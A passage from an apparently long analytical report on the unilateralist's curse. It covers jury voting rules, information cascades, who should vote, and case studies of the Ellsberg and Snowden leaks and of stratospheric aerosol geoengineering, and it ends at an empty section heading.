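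Twelve jurors each get evidence that points the right way 75 per cent of the time, and they want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. If each votes on their own evidence and conviction requires a unanimous vote, the jury will convict about one in 17 million innocent defendants and acquit 97 per cent of guilty ones.

But if the others vote honestly, a juror who considers when her vote would be decisive should vote to convict, even if her own evidence points to innocence. In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence randomise their votes, like the scientists who couldn't communicate, and vote to convict 82 per cent of the time.

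| Rule for the twelve jurors | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest voting | practically never | 97% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 17% | 43% |
| Seven votes to convict, honest voting | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Under unanimity, three jurors voting strategically would convict 11 per cent of innocent defendants, a smaller share than twelve would. Strategic voting does make the jury more accurate overall, lowering the average of its two error rates from 48 to 30 per cent. The jurors are partly correcting a badly chosen quota, but the correction removes innocent defendants' protection.

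Real jurors are supposed to require much more than a bare probability of guilt. If these twelve want to convict only when they are at least 90 per cent sure, and they vote strategically under a unanimity rule, they convict 0.6 per cent of innocent defendants and acquit 77 per cent of guilty ones. Requiring eight votes to convict instead of twelve lowers those rates to 0.3 and 16 per cent, and no juror then gains by voting against her evidence.

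This is an example of a more general result, which Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, credit to Austen-Smith and Banks. If the members of a committee share a goal and are equally competent, voting honestly is rational for all of them exactly when the committee uses the best possible rule. Sah and Stiglitz argued in 1988 that reasonably competent members would vote honestly whatever the quota, but they compared honest voting only with voting the opposite way. They left out the option that tempts the jurors, which is to convict regardless of the evidence.

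The main objection is that real jurors talk before they vote, and that a single refusal to convict may lead to a new trial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features to the model in turn. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer mistakes than any other rule. In laboratory experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, juries that needed unanimity also convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries that needed only a majority. But in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen remarks that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

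The jury result therefore shouldn't be used to predict what states will do after negotiating for years. It is more relevant to a chain of reviewers who rarely speak to each other and can each stop a risky project. A doubtful reviewer may let the project through, assuming that the others would have objected if it were dangerous. Suppose there are five reviewers whose errors follow a bell curve, and each adjusts optimally for the fact that their approval matters only if no one else objects. About 5 per cent of projects worth −1 then get through, compared with 0.01 per cent if the reviewers vote honestly, but the share of good projects they block falls from 58 to 8 per cent.

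### Who should vote?

Setting a quota also requires deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among only the actors able to take the step. They chose this group partly because it is often easy to identify, and they leave open whether others should vote too.

Restricting the vote in this way can bias it, because it leaves out actors that judged the step a bad idea and so never developed the capability. In the earlier example, where the spraying is worth −1, about three of the twenty states build a fleet because their first estimates are favourable. Those three would all vote in favour, unless any had changed their minds while building. If all twenty voted on their first estimates, a majority would approve about one time in 15,000.

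The bias arises because the same estimate determines both who votes and how they vote. If the three states replaced their first estimates with new, independent ones, a majority of them would approve only 7 per cent of the time. But a government that has just paid for a fleet is unlikely to set aside the judgement that led it to do so. It is more dependable to include the states that considered building a fleet and decided against it, provided they can be identified.

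Another possibility is to give a vote to everyone competent to judge the step. Adding voters can make the group less accurate. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time shares a majority vote with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the group is right only 79 per cent of the time. A larger group can make up for this. *Are two better than one* describes Condorcet's theorem as a justification for broad participation when voters share an aim. A majority vote among 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be right more often than the expert. But this requires their errors to be independent, and on an unfamiliar technology most of them may have relied on the same few sources.

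In principle, a group can include everyone without losing the expert's advantage, by giving votes different weights. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, proved that the best rule for members of unequal ability is always equivalent to a weighted vote with a quota. If a member judges good and bad steps equally well, and is right with probability $p$, her weight should be proportional to

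$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the weight that Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, had derived for a simpler case. The expert's vote should then count for slightly more than the votes of five people who are right 60 per cent of the time. Weighting fixes the arithmetic but requires somebody to measure competence, and for a step that nobody has taken there is no record of correct judgements to measure it by. Optimists and pessimists will each have reasons to think that their own side is better informed.

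A third group of voters is everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors able to take a step, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions of other people it would affect think it harmful. It seems morally better to count the millions. But many of them may be voting on how the step would affect them personally rather than whether it is good overall. Such a vote is a way to settle a conflict fairly, so the quota table's calculations don't apply to it. It also gives equal weight to people who would lose their homes and people who would barely notice.

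There is also a case for excluding interested parties, because their votes are weak evidence of what serves the common good. The UN Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, and Security Council Report lists reviving this neglected rule as an option for reform. Such a rule is harder to apply to a step such as cooling the planet, in which every country has an interest.

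A strict quota is nearly useless when one actor wants to vote but won't accept the result, like the fifth nation in Bostrom and colleagues' geoengineering example. The fifth still goes ahead whenever its own estimate is positive. If the group requires approval from all five instead of a majority, the probability that someone takes a step worth −1 therefore falls only from 17 to 16 per cent, but the probability of missing a step worth +1 rises from 2 to 16 per cent. The four would gain much more by persuading the fifth to accept a simple majority, which would reduce the chance of the harmful step to 3 per cent.

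## What is lost when people follow one another?

If nineteen states each study a proposal to cool the planet and refuse to act on it, their refusals are strong evidence against the idea. They are no more evidence than a single state's opinion if eighteen of the states simply copied the first, though the refusals look the same from outside. Deference tends to replace independent judgments with copies, because an actor that goes along with the others no longer shows what it would have concluded alone.

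### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even among rational people who all want the right answer. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is correct with probability $p$, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. Suppose $p$ is 75 per cent, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

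The first person follows her signal, so everyone after her can tell what it was. If the second person's signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, his evidence is balanced and he follows his own signal. Either way, everyone after him can tell what his signal was.

If the first two chose differently, their signals cancel out and the third person has only her own signal to go on. But if both adopted, she knows of two good signals, which outweigh a bad one of her own. She will adopt whether her own signal is good or bad, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

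Taking people two at a time, a cascade starts with the first pair whose signals match. Both signals are right with probability $p^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the cascade is correct with probability

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which here is 90 per cent. The group therefore locks onto the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, however many people follow. On average, only about three people use their own evidence before the cascade begins. If people toss a coin when their evidence is balanced, as they do in the original paper, the group ends up wrong 19 per cent of the time, because each choice is then a less reliable guide to the signal behind it.

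Pooling the signals works much better. With signals of this quality, a majority vote among the fifteen scientists was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 people is almost never wrong.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and all of them know that A is slightly more likely to be better than B (51 per cent against 49). Each also has a private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so the slight initial advantage decides the matter and he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from him and does the same. All hundred end up at A, even though their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B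 is better. The second person made a sensible choice for himself, but if he had followed his own signal, everyone after him would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this effect on others a "herd externality".

These results depend on people having few options. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if people can choose from a continuous range, a small difference in belief usually leads to a slightly different choice. Later people can then infer each earlier person's signal and eventually learn the truth. Cascades also can't last if someone might have arbitrarily strong evidence of their own. Decisions about novel, irreversible steps are more prone to cascades because the choice is usually yes or no and, if errors have fat tails, even an extreme estimate is fairly weak evidence.

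But cascades are easy to break. In the example with 75 per cent signals, the evidence behind a cascade amounts to two people's signals, however long it has lasted. One public report as reliable as a single signal would be enough to make the next person's own evidence matter again.

### A cascade of restraint

Bikhchandani and co-authors' 1992 paper gives an example that closely resembles a unilateralist situation. An author submits a paper to one journal after another, and each referee knows how many journals have already rejected it. One acceptance ends the process, so the only cascade that can form is one of rejection. In the same way, once one actor has taken an irreversible step, the others have nothing left to decide, so the only decision they can copy from one another is to hold back.

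Suppose the fifteen scientists now decide in turn whether to publish a discovery. Each knows that those before her have declined, and publishes if the evidence so far favours it. If the first two got bad signals, the other thirteen will stay silent even if they all got good ones. The group publishes 44 per cent of harmful papers and fails to publish 6 per cent of good ones. Naive scientists would do far worse, publishing 98.7 per cent of harmful papers, but the average of the group's two error rates is 25 per cent, the same as if one scientist had decided alone.

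If the scientists stay silent whenever their evidence is balanced, which seems a natural precaution, the first scientist decides the outcome. When she declines, a good signal only brings the second scientist back to even odds, so he declines too, whatever his signal. The third learns nothing from his refusal and is in the same position. When the fifteenth scientist's turn comes, fourteen people have declined, but only the first refusal gives her any evidence. If her own signal is good, the odds are even, but if she mistakes the fourteen refusals for independent judgements, she will think the odds against publishing are about 1.6 million to one.

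She isn't wrong to stay silent, since she has no positive case for publishing, but she is too confident. If she judged the odds correctly, she would see that a little more research could change the answer.

### Do people follow each other too much or too little?

Anderson and Holt (1997) were the first to document cascades in an experiment, according to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026). Participants took turns guessing which of two urns was in use, after seeing one private draw from it and hearing the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made them possible. Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the result in *Information Cascades*.

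But people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined the data from 13 such experiments. When participants would have done best to follow the others against their own signal, they earned only 53 per cent of what they could have, hardly more than by choosing at random. The average participant abandoned their own signal only if it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

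The real bias seems to be smaller than Weizsäcker estimated. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) point out that he estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants had been told the true figure. They redid the analysis with the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 per cent of what they could have. When they should have followed their own signal, they did so 92 per cent of the time.

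People learn from each other, but they give their own evidence somewhat too much weight. In a unilateralist situation this makes the curse worse, because an optimist who discounts the others' refusals is more likely to go ahead. It also makes those refusals more informative, because they depend more on each person's own evidence. If the group's members became better at deferring, their choices would reveal less of that evidence, and there would be less to gain from deferring to them.

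People also make the opposite mistake of counting the same evidence more than once. Agranov and co-authors describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time made a choice after seeing what earlier groups of four had chosen. The most recent choices partly repeated older ones, so a rational participant would have allowed for this and sometimes chosen the opposite of what the previous group chose. Participants rarely did this. On average, they would have earned more by using only their own signals.

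Agranov and colleagues ran their own experiment with 606 participants, most of them in groups of eight. Each group had an urn in which 60 per cent of the balls were one colour. In each of twenty rounds, everyone guessed which colour was in the majority and then saw a new draw. By the last round, a rational person who saw only their own draws would be right 81 per cent of the time. Seeing the others' guesses as well would raise this to 90 per cent, and seeing the others' draws would raise it to over 99 per cent. Participants did worse than this, but seeing others' guesses did help them. Groups of eight did better than groups of four only when members could see each other's draws as well as their guesses. This suggests that adding members to a group does little good if they can see only each other's choices.

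The most surprising result was that seeing other people's guesses helped even when everyone could see all the draws. The guesses then added no new information, yet participants who saw them were right about 5 per cent more often. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced. In those cases they chose the better-supported colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for participants who saw only the draws. Presumably the guesses helped them catch their own mistakes in reading the evidence. Imitation can therefore be useful even among people who share all their data, at least when they keep getting new evidence and can change their minds.

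### What does inaction show?

Participants in these experiments know that everyone before them got a signal and made a choice. An actor that sees others hold back usually doesn't know either. The others may have judged the step harmful, or they may never have thought of it, like the Australians who may have had no interest in rabbits.

A state's refusal to spray is much weaker evidence of harm when the state may not have studied the question. Suppose that each of nineteen other states would spray if and only if it had studied the question and got a favourable result, and that results are right 75 per cent of the time. If all nineteen have studied it, each refusal triples the odds that spraying is harmful. But if each state had only a one in ten chance of having studied it, independently of the others, all nineteen refusals together raise those odds by a factor of only 2.7, slightly less than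 one unfavourable result would.

States are also likely to overlook an idea together, because they read the same journals and hire from the same universities. If it is equally likely that all nineteen studied the question or that none did, their inaction is almost worthless as evidence. When nineteen naive states all study the question, at least one goes ahead 99.6 per cent of the time even if spraying is harmful, so the most likely explanation for their inaction is that none of them studied it. An actor should therefore give much more weight to a published assessment, or to a proposal that a government considered and rejected, than to inaction.

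Actors may also hold back because they are waiting for somebody else to go first. Anyone who can choose when to decide has a reason to wait, since they can learn from the result. Bikhchandani and co-authors' 2021 review discusses models of this kind, in which one person's action can suddenly set off many others. Inaction then shows only that the actors would rather not be first, and restraint that has lasted for years could end within a week.

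Even explicit refusals may have a common origin. Suppose sixteen of the nineteen states oppose spraying because they all trust the same climate institute, and the other three have each done their own study and are in favour. The count is sixteen to three against, but the evidence is three studies to one in favour. If all four studies are equally reliable, at 75 per cent, the odds are nine to one that spraying is beneficial. (The institute's study might of course be much better than the others, in which case it should count for more. But it shouldn't count for more just because sixteen governments have read it.)

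### Would a group learn more by sharing less?

If people copy each other too readily, limiting communication between them might help. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found something like this in a computer simulation of scientists choosing between two methods, one with a known success rate and one that was uncertain but better. Each scientist used whichever method currently looked better and shared the results with their neighbours in a network. In some conditions, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

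This happens because a run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If every scientist hears about those results, they may all give up on the method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists haven't heard about them and keep testing the method, but the network takes longer to reach the right conclusion.

Later work suggests that this *Zollman effect* is much less general than it first seemed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) varied the model's assumptions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that having fewer connections helps mainly when the problem is hard to learn about, for example because the two methods are almost equally good and each scientist collects little data. In a review of the field, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

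The effect is also difficult to apply to the unilateralist's curse because one actor's mistake can harm everyone. Zollman's scientists benefit when somebody keeps trying the unpopular method, because a failed trial does little damage and everyone can learn from it. Similarly, Banerjee's restaurant-goers harm only themselves if they pick the wrong restaurant. But a state that tries spraying the upper atmosphere exposes everybody to the risk. The argument therefore supports a variety of research programmes, where a group can afford them, but not a variety of decisions about an irreversible step. The scientists' problem was that they stopped collecting evidence, so paying someone to keep studying an unpopular option may be a better remedy than hiding results from them.

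### Judging first and pooling afterwards

Banerjee notes that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the model with 75 per cent signals, the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer falls from 10 to 5 per cent if the first five people choose without looking, and to below 3 per cent if the first ten do.

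Letting the first ten people follow their own signals leads to a few bad dinners when they are choosing restaurants, but it would recreate the curse when the step is dangerous. To follow the advice to "comply in action, defy in thought", each actor could instead write down its estimate before hearing anyone else's, without acting on it. The group could then compare and discuss the estimates, and act on the pooled view.

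The actors should write down numerical estimates, because a yes or no hides how strong each one's evidence is. They should also list their main sources, so that the group can see when sixteen opinions come from one institute. After that, open discussion should do more good than harm. Agranov and co-authors' results suggest that people interpret shared data better when they can also see how others interpret it, and the written estimates preserve what each actor thought beforehand. Those estimates can still share an error, though, and their agreement may then look like strong confirmation.

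Secrecy can rule out a wider poll, as it does for the laboratory that can't describe its discovery without revealing it. But the few people who know can still write down their views before they talk to each other. If three of them are each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one person. Close colleagues will seldom be that independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

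Social pressure causes a different problem, because people may write down what they expect the others to write. Hung and Plott ran a version of the urn experiment that rewarded participants for matching the others, and substantial cascades formed there too. Anonymity should reduce the pressure, though in a small field everyone may recognise a lone enthusiast's arguments.

Zollman (2010) found that conformity can make a group more reliable in some circumstances, and that some ways of reducing it don't help even when it does harm. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) attributes the benefit to pooling. If people start with independent evidence, going along with the majority combines it. Conformity therefore helps in this way only if people form their own judgements first.

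The same paper describes another model, in which people tend to conform and their stated opinions are especially uninformative when everyone is connected to one central person. People with fewer connections are more likely to say what they think. A respected chair who opens a meeting with their own view could easily make the other members' stated opinions less informative. Whoever collects the estimates should keep their own opinion private until everyone else has submitted theirs.

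## When does the argument fail to apply?

Actors who hold back will decline some good steps, so holding back is worthwhile only if the situation is close enough to the model. The model assumes eight conditions, and the table shows how the case for holding back changes when one of them fails.

| Condition | Effect on the case for holding back if it fails |
|---|---|
| The actors share an aim | Disappears, or reverses if the group's aim is harmful |
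| The step has one value for everyone | Disappears |
| Errors are at least partly independent | Weakens, or disappears if everyone makes the same error |
| One actor really can take the step alone | Weakens |
| The effect is hard to undo | Weakens |
| No later check would catch a mistake | Weakens, and can reverse |
| The group has no existing bias against action | Weakens, or reverses if the bias is strong |
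| Nobody has decisively better information | Disappears for the actor who has it |

### Whose good, and whose mistake?

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses in a cartel that any one of them could wreck by pulling out. If each boss waits for the others to agree before leaving, the cartel lasts longer and society is worse off. The bosses may believe that they serve the common good, and therefore that the principle of conformity applies to them. They won't discover the problem by consulting each other, so an actor also has to ask what people outside the group would think of its aim.

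The argument does not apply when actors have different goals, as even decent actors may. For example, a hot, dry state gains from a cooler planet, while other states may be harmed. The hot state may still have a reason to hold back, but that reason is fairness to the states it would harm rather than the unilateralist's curse.

The value of a step can also depend on who takes it, which makes the curse worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that actors who often misjudge a step will probably also carry it out badly. The step is then worth least when taken by the actors most likely to take it.

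Conformity also can't prevent a mistake that everyone makes. If the editors of five newspapers ask the same psychologist whether reporting a celebrity's suicide would lead to copycat deaths, and the psychologist is wrong, the editors will already agree with one another, so conforming to the group won't correct the mistake.

Sometimes no actor can take the step alone, but a few can take it together. Suppose ten groups are considering whether to start a movement for AI rights, and any two of them could start it. Starting it now would be worth −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. At least two groups will favour starting it 49 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for at least one. Requiring a partner therefore reduces the risk, but when there are many actors, one who is too optimistic can usually find another who is too.

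### Steps that someone can undo or stop

If a group can undo its mistakes with little loss, letting people act alone works well. Suppose five naive actors face steps worth +1 and −1 equally often, but undoing a harmful step limits the loss to 0.1. The average gain is then 0.47 per step, compared with 0.21 when the harm is permanent and 0.50 with perfect knowledge. But the effect has to be reversible, not just the activity. An advocacy group can end a campaign whenever it likes, but the hostility the campaign provoked may last for years.

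Armstrong argues that institutions already manage the curse in many fields, often by catching mistakes at a later stage. The researcher with a doubtful malaria drug can rely on trials to find its side effects. Suppose a molecule has a one in ten chance of being a good drug worth 100, and would otherwise do 100 of harm if it reached patients. Giving it straight to patients has an expected value of −80. If trials cost 2, stop 99 per cent of harmful molecules and pass all the good ones, sending it to trial has an expected value of about +7, so holding it back would be a mistake even though it is probably harmful.

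Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs, who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless and that usually are. The curse gives each founder reason for caution, but it is a poor argument against entrepreneurship as a whole. If 49 out of 50 ventures lose 1 each and the other gains 100, sceptics will be right about nearly every venture, but the average venture will still gain about 1. Founders and their investors also bear most of the losses themselves.

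These examples fit an idea Armstrong takes from the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions reflect a society's collective wisdom. A reader who doubts this can still accept that institutions adapt to the problems they have met. Some even use bias, as courts do when each lawyer argues only one side of the case.

But institutions can adapt only to problems that have already occurred. Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. His example is a large technology company that can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but harms a minority, perhaps by automating a whole profession, governments are unlikely to withdraw it. Armstrong thinks small companies need to worry less, because regulators can more easily stop them afterwards. That seems wrong for a small company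 working with dangerous viruses. The need for caution depends on how much harm a product can do before anyone can react, and a small company's product can sometimes do a great deal.

### The objection from history

The most serious objection is that the curse may have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made the world better. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. The 2013 version, though not the journal version, mentions Galileo, whom the Catholic Church told to stop promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed, which they admit is "embarrassing for our argumentation".

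A note in the 2013 version gives two reasons why Galileo may not fit the model. It is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, and the Church may not have cared only about the common good. A stronger reason is that other astronomers could check his claims, so an error would have done little lasting damage.

Hornbein, an online critic of the principle, goes further and argues that the curse is mostly good. People already hold back out of conformity, loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, and because it is hard to find better ways of doing things. A general rule against acting alone would slow progress even more. Hornbein grants that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but thinks that people in them already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Hornbein concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point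 to the specific harm it would do.

Hornbein's examples are weaker than the argument. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, opposed people with different aims, not peers who had judged the same question differently. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, which a hospital could try and then abandon. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, and so avoided setting off something irreversible. All four were right to act, but their cases don't show that the most optimistic of several well-meaning people is a good judge of an irreversible step.

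The point that actors may already be cautious is much harder to dismiss. Suppose that five actors fear punishment so much that they act only if they estimate a step's value at more than 2.5, when the best threshold is 1.13. Together they take only 29 per cent of steps worth +1, and almost none worth −1. If they raised their threshold by another 1.13 to allow for the curse, they would take just 2 per cent of the good steps. Adding actors would help, since twenty actors with a threshold of 2.5 would take 75 per cent of the good steps and still only 0.5 per cent of the harmful ones.

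Bostrom and colleagues accept this possibility and use it to explain how a real bias could have had good effects. If people in the past were too deferential, the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Removing only one of these opposite biases might then make things worse. The 2013 paper compares this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

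They also suggest that the historical record of mavericks may look better than it was because people remember the successes. However, they add that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme, in which case mavericks could still have done more good than harm overall.

The 2013 paper's other explanation for the success of history's mavericks is luck, since a gambler may win a bet that was foolish to make. A long run of lucky wins would normally be very unlikely, but the paper suggests that the mavericks were in effect all making the same bet, on the benefits of science and innovation. If so, their successes are much weaker evidence that they chose wisely than the same number of independent wins would be.

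If the mavericks were just lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should adopt it only where that deference has gone. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for being original and being first. It hasn't weakened everywhere, since an official who leaks secrets can still go to prison. Fear of punishment doesn't select for good judgement either, because those who act despite it may have the best evidence or may just mind the risk least.

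### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the defence research institute RAND, helped write a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 he leaked it to the *New York Times*. The history, now known as the Pentagon Papers, showed that several governments had misled the public about the war. The Defense Department had made only fifteen copies (Kobrick 2019, *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*), so few people could have leaked it. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of those people thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet.

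But his colleagues' silence was weak evidence that they thought so. A leaker risked prison, and *Rethinking the Pentagon Papers* (Schoenfeld, 2010) reports that Ellsberg put his own maximum sentence at 115 years. Some of those with access had also helped to run the war, so they had their own reasons to keep the history secret.

The refusals that Ellsberg heard were no more informative. *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from his memoir, describes how he first offered the documents to members of Congress. An aide to Senator William Fulbright feared that the government would stop sharing secrets with the Senate. Senator George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed enthusiastically but withdrew a week later. When Ellsberg's wife asked why he was so sure that the senators were wrong, he replied that he couldn't be sure, but that he was the only one who had read the documents.

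That was a good answer for the senators, but it didn't apply to colleagues who had read the same material. The exception for better information is narrow. Suppose an actor whose judgement is right 99 per cent of the time thinks a step is good. That judgement gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour. Five independent refusals from naive actors who are each right 75 per cent of the time give, on their own, odds of 243 to 1 against, so even this expert should hold back. Better information justifies ignoring the others mainly when they haven't seen the crucial evidence or haven't really judged the question.

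As a precaution, Ellsberg also kept the most sensitive diplomatic sections from the *Times*, according to The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023). The newspaper's publisher hesitated for weeks, and its outside lawyers advised against publishing. After a court stopped the *Times* from publishing, the Supreme Court allowed publication by six votes to three.

But these checks were weaker than they look, because Ellsberg needed only one willing publisher. While the case against the *Times* was in court, his supporters passed copies to the *Washington Post* and then to other papers.

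The leak seems to have done little harm. All the material was at least three years old, and Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, later wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" to national security from it. The leak may also have done less good than its fame suggests. Schoenfeld cites another contributor to the study, who said that all the important information was already public, and Ellsberg was disappointed that people talked about the legal battle instead of the war. Schoenfeld's main complaint is that an unelected official tried to force his own policy on an elected government. Because that objection is about authority, it would hold even if Ellsberg's estimate of the consequences was right.

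Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote may have left out the right people, since many outsiders might have favoured the leak. Gallup (2021) describes a poll from late June 1971 that provides some evidence for this. It found that 57 per cent of Americans had heard of the articles. Of those, 58 per cent thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 29 per cent the wrong thing. But they were judging articles that had already appeared, and Ellsberg couldn't have held such a poll beforehand without revealing the secret.

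In a note on dangerous research, the 2013 paper proposes a way around this. The actor imagines that outsiders know the secret, and asks whether they would vote to release it in the real world, where most people don't know it. This is a reasonable exercise, but actors tend to imagine voters who agree with them. The actor should also decide who gets a vote before guessing the result. Otherwise anyone can defend the principle against an awkward case by choosing voters who would have approved.

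### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People often defend a risky step by saying that someone else will take it if they don't. To see when this is a good argument, let $a$ be the step's value if the actor takes it, $b$ its value if somebody else does, and $q$ the probability that somebody else will if the actor holds back. The advantage of acting is

$$a - qb = (1-q)\,a + q\,(a-b).$$

If the step is equally harmful whoever takes it, the chance that the other party will take it anyway reduces the harm the actor is responsible for, but never makes acting an improvement. With $a = b = -1$ and $q = 0.9$, acting makes things worse by 0.1. The argument justifies acting only if the other party's version would be sufficiently worse. For example, if $a = -1$ and $b = -2$, the actor should go ahead if $q$ is more than one half.

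An actor that assumes it is decisive sets $q$ to zero. That is right when it doesn't matter who acts, because the second term is then zero. When it does matter who acts, the actor has to consider both terms, and should still lower its estimate of $a$ in the first term to allow for what the others' restraint implies.

Among naive actors, the prediction that someone else will act is often true, but only before they have decided. Once nineteen states have studied a step and declined to take it, the twentieth needs a specific reason to think that one of them will change its mind. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Twenty states might all prefer that nobody acts, and still rush ahead because each expects one of the others to take a worse version of the step.

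Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's bomb project. His argument had the right form, because a German bomb would have been much worse than a British one. But he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use a bomb offensively. In the terms above, his $q$ and $a$ were both too high.

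Sometimes an actor can ask another directly. While the *New York Times* was preparing its articles, its editors learned that Ellsberg had given documents to a congressman, and feared that he would pass them to a rival paper. The Intercept recounts that one editor went to see him, and he promised not to. An actor can also create the competitors it fears. Ellsberg had lent about 1,000 pages to researchers at a think tank, who thought he was being too cautious and secretly gave a copy to the *Times*.

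Racing isn't always the best response, even when a rival really might go ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could each develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A race is the only stable outcome in one scenario, but in another the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, even though it would probably win.

### Diagnosing a leak: Edward Snowden

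In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked many classified documents about American surveillance and other intelligence work. Ellsberg said that the resulting debate in Congress would not have happened without Snowden (PRI, 2013). The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" to national security, and cited a Defense Department review that identified 13 high-risk issues. The committee approved its report unanimously (Bhandari, 2016, *House Intelligence Committee Releases Snowden Report Summary*) but published only a short summary at the time. The Century Foundation, a think tank, published a rebuttal that called the summary "aggressively dishonest".

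This can usefully be treated as two leaks, one of documents that concerned individual privacy and one of documents that did not. According to The Washington Times (2016), the committee put the total at 1.5 million documents and said that most of them concerned military, defence and intelligence matters and had nothing to do with individual privacy.

Several of the argument's conditions fail for the documents on surveillance of the public. Officials who ran the programmes had an interest in keeping them secret, and anyone who exposed them risked prison, so his colleagues' silence was weak evidence that disclosure would be harmful. The people under surveillance had no say, because they didn't know about it. The curse gives little reason to think this part of the leak was a mistake.

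The military documents fit the model much better. Most people with access presumably wanted to protect American troops, so their restraint is better evidence that disclosure would be harmful. Nobody could make the documents secret again once they were disclosed. Giving them to journalists added a check, but each additional outlet also raised the chance that one would publish something harmful.

Snowden can't have had decisively better information about most of these documents either. If the committee's figure is right, reading them all at one a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken more than eight years. Ellsberg, by contrast, could say he had read what he was leaking. A smaller leak, limited to surveillance documents that Snowden had read, would probably have started the same debate with much less risk.

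## Does solar geoengineering fit the model?

So far, this report has assumed that twenty states can each cool the planet alone. That example is based on a real proposal, *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would spray fine reflective particles, usually sulphates, into the upper atmosphere so that slightly less sunlight reaches the ground. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo injected about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by about half a degree over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper. A summary of the same work, ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, puts the cost of a full-scale programme at perhaps $10–20 billion a year, far less than the trillions involved in decarbonisation. The cooling would be fast and global, but the particles stay up for only a year or two, so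 the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

### How far can the spraying be undone?

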